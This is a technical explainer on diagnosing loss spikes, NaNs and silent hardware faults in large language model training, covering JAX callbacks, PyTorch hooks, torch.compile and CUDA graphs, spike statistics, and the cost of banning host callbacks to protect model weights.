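# Host callbacks for debugging loss spikes, NaNs and hardware faults in large training runs, and what banning them would cost

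## What can go wrong in a large training run, and why is it hard to look inside?

Training a large language model sets billions of numbers, called weights, by repeating one calculation hundreds of thousands of times on many specialized chips. When a run goes wrong, engineers need values from inside the program running on those chips, which they get with prints, callbacks and hooks. Security engineers who fear theft of the weights would like to close the path these tools use.

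One such failure happened during the training of a model with 375 billion parameters (weights), which the K2 Team described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Near step 199,555, the loss, which measures the error of the model's predictions, jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The same jump occurred when training resumed from the last saved copy, and an engineer had to decide how far back to restart.

### One training step

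That model went through 450,000 steps of pre-training, and every step has the same parts. The program first loads a batch, in this run 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 33.6 million tokens. In the forward pass the batch goes through 61 layers, which consist mostly of multiplications by weights. At each position the last layer produces one score, a logit $z_i$, for each of the 250,624 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

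$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.41 for the right token. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.4. A loss of 18 is much worse than that, and means the damaged model put nearly all its probability on wrong tokens.

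The backward pass then computes the gradient $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Its length, $\|g\| = \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$, is the gradient norm. If the norm exceeds a threshold, here 1.0, the program multiplies the whole gradient by $1.0/\|g\|$. This step, called clipping, limits how much one strange batch can contribute.

The optimizer then changes the weights. The K2 Team used AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a correction that matters only early on, the update is

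$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.95\,v + 0.05\,g^2, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} + \lambda w\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (at most $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ in this run), $\lambda$ is a small pull toward zero and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. About every 250 steps the program also writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer's averages and the position in the data. A bad step leaves its mark in $w$, $m$ and $v$, so the steps after it start from damaged numbers even if their own data are fine.

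### Spikes, divergence and NaNs

A loss spike is a sharp jump of the loss above its recent level. To count spikes, the K2 Team compared the loss $y_t$ at step $t$ with its rolling median $\tilde{y}_t$, in units of the usual scatter around that median:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - \tilde{y}_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when $z_t$ passes 5 and ends once it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the first phase of the 375-billion-parameter run, half of the spikes on the path to the final model lasted four steps or fewer. If the loss climbs and does not come back down, the run has diverged.

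Other failures come from the way computers store numbers. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for an exponent, which sets the range, and most of the rest for a fraction, which sets the precision. Training code mixes several formats because numbers with fewer bits take less memory and multiply faster.

| Format | Bits | Largest finite value | Gap between 1 and the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
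| fp32 | 32 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 |
| bf16 | 16 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 |
| fp16 | 16 | 65,504 | 0.00098 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 8 | 448 | 0.125 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 8 | 57,344 | 0.25 |

bf16 has about the same range as fp32 but far less precision. fp16 is more precise than bf16 but covers a smaller range. The K2 Team ran the forward and backward passes in bf16 but kept the master copy of the weights in fp32, and the table shows why. In bf16, subtracting 0.00014 from a weight of 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, so the update is lost.

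A result too large for its format usually becomes infinity. Infinity minus infinity, infinity divided by infinity and zero divided by zero have no defined value, so the hardware returns NaN, "not a number". In fp16, a naive softmax can produce a NaN from a logit of only 12, because $e^{12}$ is about 163,000, which overflows to infinity, and the division then gives NaN. Library versions avoid this by subtracting the largest logit first, but hand-written code may not. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. Gradient clipping can spread one through the entire model in a single step, because a NaN in the gradient makes the norm NaN, the program multiplies every gradient by a factor computed from that norm, and the optimizer writes the result into every weight. Many training programs therefore check for NaNs before the update and skip it if they find one.

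### Four families of cause

Even with clean data and correct code, training can become unstable because of the optimization dynamics, the way step size, gradients and the shape of the loss interact. In plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, in a valley with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by $1 - \eta h$. If $\eta h$ is 0.5, the distance halves. If it is 3, the factor is −2, so each step lands the weights on the opposite wall, twice as far out. The distance grows whenever $\eta h$ is above 2. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model and the loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2/2$, whose curvature across the valley is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. If training starts where the valley is too steep for the learning rate, the weights bounce from wall to wall and the loss spikes. The paper lists as an open problem whether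 spikes in large runs work this way.

Reports from large runs don't settle what causes loss spikes either. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, trains mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links its loss spikes to outliers, or abnormally large values, in these expert layers, and reports that the routing seems to make the outliers worse. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. Two changes kept training stable, one to the routing and one that capped large values, but the paper gives no full theory of why they work.

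The second family of failures comes from low-precision arithmetic. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that look healthy for most of training and then fail without recovering. Adam-type optimizers let the average logit drift away from zero. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, but the gaps between neighboring bf16 numbers widen as the numbers grow. Between 512 and 1,024 the gap is 4, so logits of 900 and 901 round to the same number and the difference in probability between those two tokens is lost. In tests on models with 28 million parameters, the version that kept its output layer entirely in bf16 failed first, the usual mixture of bf16 and fp32 failed later, and fp32 stayed stable in all five repetitions. Changing only the precision changed whether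 and when the runs failed, which is good evidence that precision was a cause. However, the team used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures, and they acknowledge that natural spikes in larger models may differ.

*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a production-scale model of about 210 billion parameters. It traces most of the model's loss spikes to insufficient precision and to outliers in the activations, the values that layers pass on. Rounding to bf16 could make two close routing scores equal and send a token to a different expert. It also corrupted the counts of tokens per expert, because 256 + 1 rounds to 256 in bf16. Outliers also appear in DeepSeek's account, and the two families probably overlap, with the optimizer producing large values that the number format then handles badly.

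Some problems come from ordinary bugs in software and data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes two spikes at the very start of training to low-diversity text, such as a single token repeated across an 8,192-token sequence. A sorting step had also placed duplicate chunks at the same point in every portion of the data, which caused regular dips in the loss. Later, when the team moved from 32 machines to 16, a secondary loss that tracks the balance between experts fell noticeably. This happened because the framework computed a running average in a way that depended on the number of machines, and nothing was wrong with the model. Other bugs produce no visible event. *TTrace* (Jiang, 2025) describes a checking tool for distributed training that detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

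The last type of failure is faulty hardware. A chip that stops working is easy to notice. Silent data corruption, which *TrainSDC* (2026) defines as a hardware fault producing a wrong result without any error signal, is worse. More chips and longer runs raise the odds. For example, at an invented rate of one silent fault per million chip-days, a 100-day run on 10,000 chips would have about a 63% chance of at least one. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) simulated intermittent faults, which caused NaNs, short spikes in the loss and gradient norm, and lasting deviations in the weights. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) covers permanent GPU faults. In the most deceptive outcome, the loss settled slightly above where it should have been, without a spike or NaN.

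A NaN or a short spike that recovers could come from any of the four causes. The remedies are very different (a lower learning rate, a wider number format, a code fix, a new chip), so engineers want more than the loss curve. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large run with only one isolated spike and credits fixes guided by detailed logging of the optimizer and the model's individual experts. That explanation is the team's judgment, since there was no comparison run without the logging.

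### Host, accelerator and computation graph

Chips called accelerators, such as GPUs or Google's TPUs, do this arithmetic. They hold the weights while they work, but they do not run Python or write log files. The host, the ordinary computer they are attached to, does both. In the K2 Team's cluster, each host had eight GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece.

No single accelerator can hold such a model. At four bytes per number, the weights of the 375-billion-parameter model fill about 1.5 terabytes, and AdamW's two averages would triple that. Engineers therefore shard the model, so that each accelerator stores and updates only a slice. Even the gradient norm, a single number, requires a sum across all the accelerators. JAX, Google's Python library for array computation, normally runs a separate copy of the same program on every host, and according to JAX's guide to multi-host work, each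 process can address only its own local devices. An engineer who wants to inspect the weights of layer 40 may therefore find that no single host has all of them.

The volume of data is another obstacle. For one batch, a single layer outputs 6,144 values for each of 33.6 million tokens, or about 412 gigabytes in bf16. All 61 layers together output about 25 terabytes per step. Engineers can't record all of it, so they have to choose what to extract, often before they know what went wrong.

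Compilation also makes a run harder to inspect. When a programmer marks a function with `jax.jit`, JAX first traces it by calling it once with placeholders, called tracers, that have a shape and a number type but no values, and recording each operation. The result is the computation graph, a fixed list of array operations that the XLA compiler turns into a program for the accelerator, as Google's *Control JAX compilation with jax.jit* explains. XLA may fuse several operations into one, in which case an intermediate result may never reach the chip's main memory.

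An ordinary `print` therefore runs at the wrong time. The following lines adapt a short example from JAX's *External callbacks*:

```python
@jax.jit
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    print("plain:", y)
    jax.debug.print("in-graph: {}", y)
    return 2 * y

f(2)
# plain: JitTracer(~int32[])
# in-graph: 3
```

The plain `print` is Python code, so it runs during tracing, when `y` is only a placeholder for a single 32-bit integer. The other line adds an operation to the graph, and each time the compiled program reaches it, the accelerator sends the value of `y` to the host, which prints it (here, 3). If `f(5)` is called next, only the second line appears, with a 6, because a repeated call with matching inputs uses the compiled program and skips the Python, according to JAX's *Tracing*.

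The K2 Team trained with PyTorch, the other main framework, which runs operations one at a time by default. In PyTorch, a plain `print` shows actual values, but only for the local slice, and the host has to wait for the accelerator to deliver them. Jiang points out that it is also hard to tell whether an intermediate value is correct, particularly in low precision, where some rounding error is normal.

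`jax.debug.print` uses a host callback, which passes an array from the accelerator to ordinary code on the host. Weights are also arrays, so a callback could pass them just as easily. This is a serious vulnerability in a cluster meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host. Engineers who have to rescue a failing run have reason to object, since banning callbacks would remove their most direct view of what the chips are computing. How much they would lose depends on how often they need raw values for a diagnosis, rather than a few statistics computed on the accelerator or a checkpoint examined inside the protected area.

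## How do prints, callbacks and hooks get values out of a running program?

Suppose an engineer suspects layer 40 of a model and wants to know the largest activation it produces. In JAX this takes one extra line in the model code, where `h` is the layer's output:

```python
jax.debug.print("layer 40 max: {}", jnp.abs(h).max())
```

### From accelerator memory to a line of text

The number goes through five stages on its way to the screen.

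1. While JAX traces the training step, the line adds three operations to the computation graph: an absolute value, a maximum and a host callback. The callback operation includes a pointer, which is the address in the host's memory of the Python function that will do the printing.
2. XLA compiles the graph and sets aside a place in accelerator memory for the maximum, since the host can only receive a value that exists in memory.
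3. The accelerators run the program. If `h` is sharded, each one finds the largest value in its own slice, and they compare these over the network.
4. The result crosses the link from accelerator to host. GPUs and TPUs use different mechanisms for this, but all of them copy the data, according to JAX's *Compiled prints and breakpoints*.
5. On the host, JAX wraps the copy as an ordinary CPU array and calls the Python function, which formats the text and writes it out.

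The accelerator may not wait for the last stage, so a printed line can appear after the training step has returned its result. A program that needs all its prints to finish before it continues has to call `jax.effects_barrier()`, which waits for them. If the process crashes while prints are still pending, the line that would have explained the crash may never appear.

### JAX's three callbacks

`jax.debug.print` is a thin wrapper around `jax.debug.callback`, which runs any Python function the engineer supplies, such as one that writes to a file or draws a plot. Two other JAX callbacks, `jax.pure_callback` and `jax.experimental.io_callback`, can also send a value back into the graph. An older module, `host_callback`, did all of this through one interface, but JAX deprecated it on March 20, 2024.

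The callbacks differ mainly in how they behave under JAX's transformations, which take a function and produce a new one. `jit` compiles a function. `vmap` turns a function of one example into a function of a whole batch. `grad` produces a function's derivative, so every training step uses it or a variant of it. `scan` runs a loop inside the graph, and programmers often use it for a stack of identical layers. A single print in the source then produces one line per layer.

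| | `pure_callback` | `io_callback` | `debug.callback` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a value to the graph | yes | yes | no |
| Works under `jit` | yes | yes | yes |
| Works under `vmap` | yes | only if unordered | yes |
| Works under `grad` | only with a hand-written derivative | not on values being differentiated | yes |
| Works under `scan` | yes | yes | yes |
| Guaranteed to run | no | yes | no |

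`pure_callback` is for functions that have no side effects and whose result depends only on their arguments, such as a SciPy routine that JAX lacks. The compiler may run such a function twice or not at all, so `pure_callback` is a poor choice for inspecting a running program. In an example from JAX's guide, the function prints a message and returns 0. The message appears if the program uses the 0, but otherwise the compiler deletes the call and nothing is printed.

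A callback can also fire when it shouldn't. In another example from the guide, a callback raises an error if a number is negative. The code runs without error when applied to 0, 1, 2 and 3 one at a time, but under `vmap` it stops with "value of x is 0". `vmap` generally replaces an if-statement with code that runs both branches for every element and then selects a result, so the error branch runs even when no number is negative.

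`io_callback` is for functions with side effects. The compiler keeps the call even if nothing uses its output, and `ordered=True` keeps several calls in sequence. JAX raises an error if the callback receives a value that JAX is differentiating, such as an activation in the forward pass. `io_callback` therefore fits better after the backward pass, for example to log the gradient norm just before the optimizer uses it.

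`debug.callback` returns nothing, so JAX can carry it through `grad` without needing a derivative for it. Under `grad` it runs only in the forward pass, however. To see a gradient, the engineer has to insert a function that leaves its input unchanged but has a backward rule with a print in it. This version adapts the one in JAX's guide:

```python
@jax.custom_vjp
def show_grad(x):
    return x

def forward(x):
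    return x, None

def backward(_, g):
    jax.debug.print("gradient: {}", g)
    return (g,)

show_grad.defvjp(forward, backward)
jax.grad(lambda x: 2.0 * show_grad(x))(1.0)
# gradient: 2.0
```

Two prints of unrelated values can come out in either order, because the compiler tracks which values depend on which but not the order of the lines in the source. `ordered=True` fixes this for `debug.print` as well, but it raises an error under transformations that run code in parallel, such as `pmap`, an older way of spreading a function over several accelerators.

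`jax.debug.breakpoint()` pauses the program and lets the engineer interactively inspect any value in the functions then running. It uses `debug.callback` and adds more overhead than a print, because it forces all those values into memory and may copy them all to the host. Pausing one accelerator also holds up every other accelerator waiting for its results, so I expect few teams to use it in a production run.

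### Hooks in PyTorch

In PyTorch's default way of running, called eager mode, there is no compiled graph to get values out of, so a probe can be an ordinary function. A forward hook is a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen layer has computed its output:

```python
def report(module, inputs, output):
    print("max:", output.abs().max().item())

handle = model.layers[40].register_forward_hook(report)
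```

From then on, each forward pass through that layer prints one number, until `handle.remove()` removes the hook. A backward hook does the same for gradients. An engineer can register one on a layer, where it receives the gradients of the layer's inputs and outputs, or on a single tensor (PyTorch's word for an array). Hooks can also return a replacement for the value they receive, so a carelessly written one can change the training.

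Calling the hook takes little time. The slow part of this example is `.item()`, which turns a number on the GPU into a Python number. PyTorch queues GPU operations and lets Python continue before they finish, so in a healthy run the host stays well ahead of the GPU and the queue never empties. `.item()` makes the host wait until the GPU has caught up. By then the queue is empty, and the GPU sits idle while Python prepares the next operation. In an August 2026 post on the PyTorch developer log, Edward Yang describes this as an easy way to end up limited by the host's speed.

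With the hook above on all 61 layers of the K2 Team's model, the host would stop 61 times in each forward pass. A better hook leaves each maximum on the GPU and adds it to a list. The program reads the whole list at the end of the step, so the host stops only once to get the same 61 numbers.

A hook moves data to the host only when the code inside it reads a value. Distributed training also depends on hooks. PyTorch's libraries for training on many GPUs use them in the backward pass to start sending gradients over the network while the GPU is still computing the remaining gradients. Banning hooks altogether on a cluster would break this, and people could still read tensors in other ways.

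### Hooks and prints under torch.compile

Large runs often give up some of eager mode's convenience for speed. `torch.compile` traces PyTorch code into graphs and compiles them, much as `jax.jit` does. Unlike `jax.jit`, when it reaches Python code it cannot trace, it ends the graph by default, runs that code as normal Python, and starts a new graph afterwards. PyTorch developers call this a graph break.

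Ordinary `print` calls, logging calls and `.item()` can each cause a graph break, according to PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025). The print still works, but the compiler can no longer optimize across the break. One setting avoids the break by moving prints to the end of the traced function. If the program has overwritten a tensor by then, the output shows the new values instead of those at the original `print` call.

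The slowdown from a graph break depends on the model. In a May 2026 post on PyTorch's developer log, William Wen described a change that merges graphs split by breaks in nested function calls. Models in which many graphs merged ran up to 15% faster, with a geometric mean speedup of 8%. These were open-source benchmark models, including object detectors, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much a few prints would slow a large language model.

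At first, `torch.compile` ignored hooks on layers without any warning (Constable, 2023, *PyTorch 2.0 NNModule Support*). It now supports them in part, and a forward hook works if the engineer installs it before compilation and doesn't change it afterward. By default, PyTorch does not check whether hooks have been added or removed since compilation, because checking takes time at every call. An engineer who adds a hook to a compiled model may therefore see no output and wrongly conclude that the layer never ran. Setting `skip_nnmodule_hook_guards=False` restores the checks but slows the program.

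Backward hooks work under `torch.compile` with similar limits, but their timing changes. The compiled backward pass delivers all its gradients at once, so the hooks for a series of layers fire together at the end. This doesn't interfere with reading gradient norms, but it's a problem for an engineer who wants to stop the pass at the first bad layer. The page, last updated in January 2026, still includes a to-do item to confirm that backward hooks work.

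Some hooks contain code the compiler can't trace. In the forum thread *Hooks, dynamo, and unsupported builtins*, a user who wanted to call C code from hooks marked them to run outside the compiler. The hooks then work, but the graph is still split around them.

Since May 2026 there has been a better option. PyTorch's *Printing and Inspecting Tensors Inside torch.compile* (2026) presents a set of tools that avoid graph breaks:

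- `torch._higher_order_ops.print` prints a tensor in the forward pass and is the closest match to `jax.debug.print`.
- `debug_grad_log(a, b)` prints the gradient norms of the tensors `a` and `b` during the backward pass.
- `@leaf_function` marks a Python function that the compiler should call without looking inside, so it can write to files or compute hashes. A second function attached to it can receive the gradients.
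- `install_debug_prints`, a recipe in the accompanying guide, adds prints for the activations and gradients of every layer.

This brings compiled PyTorch roughly level with JAX, and `@leaf_function` is effectively a host callback. The post's examples show that the tools work without breaking the graph, but not how much the tools slow down a fully optimized program. The post gives no timings, and its examples use a backend called `aot_eager`, which traces the graph but runs the operations without optimizing them.

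### CUDA graphs

NVIDIA GPUs have a further layer called a CUDA graph, a recording of a sequence of GPU operations that the host can replay with a single call. This saves the host a lot of time when it would otherwise launch thousands of small operations one by one. Despite its name, a CUDA graph has little to do with the computation graph. `torch.compile` uses CUDA graphs in its `reduce-overhead` mode.

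The recording contains only GPU work. Operations that make the host wait for a GPU value, such as `.item()` and `.cpu()`, cause the recording to fail with an error, according to NVIDIA's *Capture Failures*. NVIDIA's *Quick Checklist* lists `print(tensor)` among the calls to remove beforehand. Other Python code, such as a line that increases a counter, runs once during the recording and never again, without raising an error.

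Hooks can be skipped in the same way. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors* tests a container module with three layers inside it. The test turns the model into a CUDA graph with PyTorch's `make_graphed_callables`, then registers a forward hook on each of the four modules and runs the model. Only the container's hook fires. PyTorch runs a module's hook when Python calls that module, and here Python calls only the container, which replays the recorded graph.

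Even a probe that runs can collect wrong values, because the recording writes its results to the same memory each time. In another of NVIDIA's examples, a program computes $x^2+1$ for $x = 0, 1, 2$ and stores each result in a list. The list should hold 1, 2 and 5, but it holds 5, 5 and 5 because all three entries refer to the same memory. Copying each result before the next run fixes this.

NVIDIA's *Writing Sync-Free Code* recommends moving any logging that needs GPU values outside the recorded region. In practice, the recorded region computes a statistic on the GPU and leaves it in memory, and code outside the region reads it afterwards. The engineer has to choose which statistics to compute before recording.

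### How much data a probe moves

The amount of data a probe sends usually accounts for most of its overhead. One layer of the K2 Team's model produces 412 gigabytes of activations per step, but their maximum takes only 4 bytes in fp32, about 100 billion times less. If the link between an accelerator and its host carries 50 gigabytes per second (an assumed round figure), sending all the activations over one link would take about 8 seconds. Almost all the time needed to send the maximum would be the fixed overhead of making a transfer.

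A plain print of the whole array would also transfer far more data than it displayed. NumPy, the Python library that formats the text, shortens any array of more than 1,000 elements and by default shows only the first three and last three entries along each dimension. For an array of 4,096 sequences by 8,192 tokens by 6,144 values, it would display 216 numbers out of 206 billion.

The activations are spread over many accelerators, so no single link has to carry them all. If each of 4,096 accelerators handled one sequence, it would send about 101 megabytes per layer, which would take about 2 milliseconds at the assumed speed. All 61 layers would take about an eighth of a second, which is tolerable for a single step. But the hosts would still have to store 25 terabytes for that step, and 2.5 petabytes for a hundred steps.

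### Sharded arrays and many hosts

The choice of probe determines whether the transfer stays spread out. By default, `jax.debug.print` shows the whole array, so it must first collect all the slices over the network (an all-gather), according to its reference page in JAX's documentation. JAX's guide adds that with `pjit`, JAX's older name for compiling a sharded program, the print synchronizes all the accelerators and puts the full value on a single one.

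Gathering the activations above would fail, because 412 gigabytes do not fit into a GPU with 141 gigabytes of memory. Training programs often split a batch into smaller pieces and process them one after another, so the array in memory may be much smaller. But gathering it still takes up network capacity that the training needs.

The option `partitioned=True` skips the all-gather and prints each slice where it is. But with a print in each of 61 layers on 4,096 accelerators, every training step would produce 249,856 pieces of output, spread over the logs of hundreds of hosts. PyTorch's new print operator also prints each slice of a sharded tensor where it is, and labels each line with the number of the process that wrote it.

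How `pure_callback` and `io_callback` run depends on how the program shards its arrays. In JAX's source code as of April 2024, if the compiler divides the arrays automatically, the callback runs once on the complete value, by default through the first accelerator in the list, so the output appears on only one host. If the programmer divides the arrays by hand, the callback runs separately for each accelerator. That version could not compile a callback in a program that mixed the two approaches.

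A callback that returns a value to the graph also delays everything computed from that value until the host returns it. JAX's guide describes this overhead as potentially significant but gives no figure. Accelerators in a large run exchange results many times per step, so one slow host can delay thousands of them. `debug.callback` returns no value, so the program doesn't have to wait for one, but the copying and any all-gather are still necessary.

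Engineers can reduce this overhead by making the callback conditional. `jax.lax.cond` chooses between two branches inside the graph, so a program can check a statistic that takes little compute at every step and send data to the host only when the statistic looks wrong. Some tools for finding NaNs also rely on conditional callbacks. Under `vmap`, however, the callback may run even when the condition is false, for the same reason that the error callback above ran on the number 0.

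### Compiled programs that cannot be reused

Compiling a large training step can take a long time, and a long run restarts many times. JAX can store compiled programs on disk and load them after a restart. It looks up each program by a key computed from the graph, the software version, the compiler options and the arrangement of the accelerators.

Host callbacks prevent JAX from reusing compiled programs across restarts. The graph contains a pointer to the Python function, and that address changes from one run to the next even if the code is identical. According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, JAX therefore does not cache these programs. A single forgotten `jax.debug.print` in the training step makes every host recompile the program after every restart.

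Steps within a run still share one compiled program, which includes the callback. The penalty applies at each restart, so it is highest when a run keeps failing, which is also when engineers are most likely to have added prints. Once they remove the prints, the graph should match the stored version again.

The pointer also makes it harder to export a graph, that is, to save it to a file that another process, perhaps on another machine, can load and run. The pointer is an address in the original process's memory, so it isn't valid in the new process. Either the engineer removes the callbacks before exporting, or the system that loads the file needs another way to find the function. A cluster that accepts only exported graphs would therefore probably have to exclude today's callbacks, whatever its security policy.

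### Probes that change the computation

A probe can also change the number it is meant to show. JAX's guide warns that adding a print changes the program XLA compiles, so XLA may fuse operations differently and the results may differ numerically.

Printing an intermediate value can change a program's result. For example, a program might compute $(x + 1) - x$ in bf16 with $x = 256$. If the compiler fuses the two operations, it may keep the intermediate result in fp32, where $256 + 1 = 257$, and the answer is 1. If an engineer prints the intermediate result, the accelerator has to write it to memory as a bf16 number, and 257 rounds to 256. If the subtraction then uses the stored value, the answer is 0. Neither version has a bug, but the engineer can see the intermediate value only in the version with the print.

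These differences are usually tiny. But many of the bugs that engineers add prints to find come from rounding or the compiler, and adding a probe changes where some of them appear.

In April 2024, the GitHub user francois-rozet (2024) reported in *jax.nn.softmax is inconsistent under jax.jit* that JAX's softmax gave different results with and without compilation. The program took the softmax along the first dimension of a test array that had three elements along that dimension and one along each of the others. The user wrote that adding a `jax.debug.print` of one input element "weirdly fixes the issue".

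A JAX developer traced the fault to a part of XLA that replaces any softmax pattern it finds in the graph with a ready-made CPU routine. Another participant pointed out that this routine works only along the last dimension. The test array's last dimension has length 1, and a softmax over a single element is always 1. By then the newest version of JAX no longer showed the fault, probably because an unrelated change to softmax had altered the graph enough that XLA no longer matched the pattern. Nobody in the thread worked out why the print helped, but it may well have prevented the match in the same way. The developer found the cause by comparing the compiled programs of two JAX versions, without using a print.

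That bug affected only CPUs. The PyTorch forum post *NaNs with torch.compile (inductor, mode="reduce-overhead"), OOM with backend="cudagraphs"* is less conclusive but closer to the situation of a big training run. It describes training a model on more than 40 machines with eight GPUs each. NaNs appeared after some steps in `reduce-overhead` mode, but never in eager mode or the compiler's default mode, and never on a single machine. The prints and checks that the engineer added to find the first NaN caused graph breaks, and the NaNs usually went away.

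The engineer couldn't share the code because of company policy, and the post doesn't identify a cause. I suspect the CUDA graphs rather than fusion, since the default mode also fuses operations and ran without trouble. The run used PyTorch 2.4, which predates the print operator that doesn't split the graph. That operator might have made it possible to locate the NaNs without making them disappear, although it also adds something to the compiled program.

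Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025 while serving its Claude models. A latent bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs affected an approximate operation that picks the most probable next tokens, and it disrupted requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks (InfoQ, 2025). The symptoms depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The engineers eventually replaced the operation with an exact one.

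In all three cases, a clean result with the probe in place would have been misleading. An engineer can guard against this by running the program with and without the probe from the same starting point and comparing a value that both runs produce anyway, such as the loss. If the values differ by more than rounding would explain, the probe has changed the computation.

A statistic that the training step returns as an ordinary output also changes the graph, so avoiding callbacks does not remove the problem. But a team can include such statistics from the first day of a run with little overhead, and the measurements then come from the same program that fails. Leaving prints in permanently is harder, because the program must then be compiled again at every restart.

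## How do engineers trace a loss spike to its cause?

A loss curve is noisy even in a healthy run, so engineers first have to decide which jumps count as spikes. The K2 Team used the same rule for *K2-V2* (2025), a model with 70 billion parameters, and for *K2-Horizon*, a family of six models that includes the one with 375 billion parameters. Under this rule, a spike is any loss with a score $z$ above 5. The score, introduced earlier, measures how far the loss is above its rolling median, in units of the usual scatter (1.4826 MAD).

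In one spike of the 375B run, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step:

$$z = \frac{1.07-0.89}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}} \approx 15$$

The usual scatter was therefore about 0.012, and any loss above roughly 0.95 would have counted as a spike at that point. Training continued unaffected.

An ordinary mean and standard deviation would work badly here. Suppose a spike has just held the loss at 3 for 150 of the window's 2,100 steps. The mean would rise from 0.89 to 1.04 and the standard deviation from 0.012 to about 0.54, so the next jump to 1.07 would go unnoticed. The median and the MAD would barely change.

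The score measures each jump in the loss relative to the noise of the same run. Larger batches make the loss smoother, so smaller jumps pass the threshold. Spike counts from different runs are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

The K2 Team applied this detector to every step of its pre-training runs, including branches it later discarded by resuming from a checkpoint.

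| Run | Steps | Spikes on the path to the final model | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of spikes in the first 40% of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% |

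In phase 1 of the 375B run, 69% of the spikes happened on discarded branches, compared with 35% in phase 2. The counts include spikes from every attempt at the same steps, so there were fewer distinct problems than spikes.

Most spikes on the final path were short, but their heights varied widely. The median spike in phase 1 peaked at about 17 times the usual scatter, close to the example above, and the largest peaked at about 950 times. On one discarded branch, the loss spiked from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps.

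The runs that held the learning rate constant had 43% to 67% of their spikes in the first 40% of the run, fairly close to the 40% expected if spikes came at a steady rate. The 0.9B run, whose learning rate decayed, had 91% of its spikes in that period, and most of the spikes in *K2-V2*, which also used a decaying rate, came early too. The K2 Team suspects that a constant learning rate makes spikes continue late in a run. That is plausible, but the runs also differ in size and data.

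The gradient norm gave little advance warning of loss spikes. The K2 Team modeled the chance that a spike begins at a given step, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. When the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation above normal (on a log scale), the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times as high in phase 2. Elevated norms 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect on the odds. The team notes that the rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike.

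Even that signal is weak, because spikes are rare. Phase 1 had at most 1.3 per thousand steps, counting discarded branches. With the gradient norm two standard deviations above normal, the chance of a spike starting at the next step would still be below 0.5%.

### Triggers and underlying instability

The batch on which a spike begins is an obvious possible cause, and it is easy to check because the host loaded the data and can load it again. *Mellum2 Technical Report* used this check to find sequences made of a single repeated token. But a batch may only trigger an instability that was already there.

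In the K2-Horizon runs, the batches alone did not determine the number of loss spikes. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches at every step, but the 7B model had 403 spikes on its final path and the 32B model had 100. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and had 225 and 30 spikes. The models in each pair have different architectures, and the 7B and 32B models also had different learning rates, so the comparison can't show why the counts differed.

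Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this directly on small models with fast spikes, which recover by themselves. Ignoring the tokens with the highest loss, as few as 0.2% of the total, removed the visible spikes but slowed the model's learning. Skipping the batch that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next one. Giving the normalization layers learnable scale factors worked better, making fast spikes much rarer in all five pairs of otherwise identical runs.

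*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters, attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimizer state, and sometimes to malfunctioning accelerators. Narrow spikes did little harm in that project, but wide ones could unbalance the experts, and the imbalance then tended to get worse. Unbalanced experts found after a spike may therefore be a result of the spike.

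### Adam's second moment

Plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam divides each weight's update by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of its squared gradient (the "second moment"), so its effective curvature is roughly the ordinary curvature divided by $\sqrt{v}$. As the gradients shrink during training, $v$ shrinks too, and the effective curvature can pass the threshold even if the shape of the loss has not changed.

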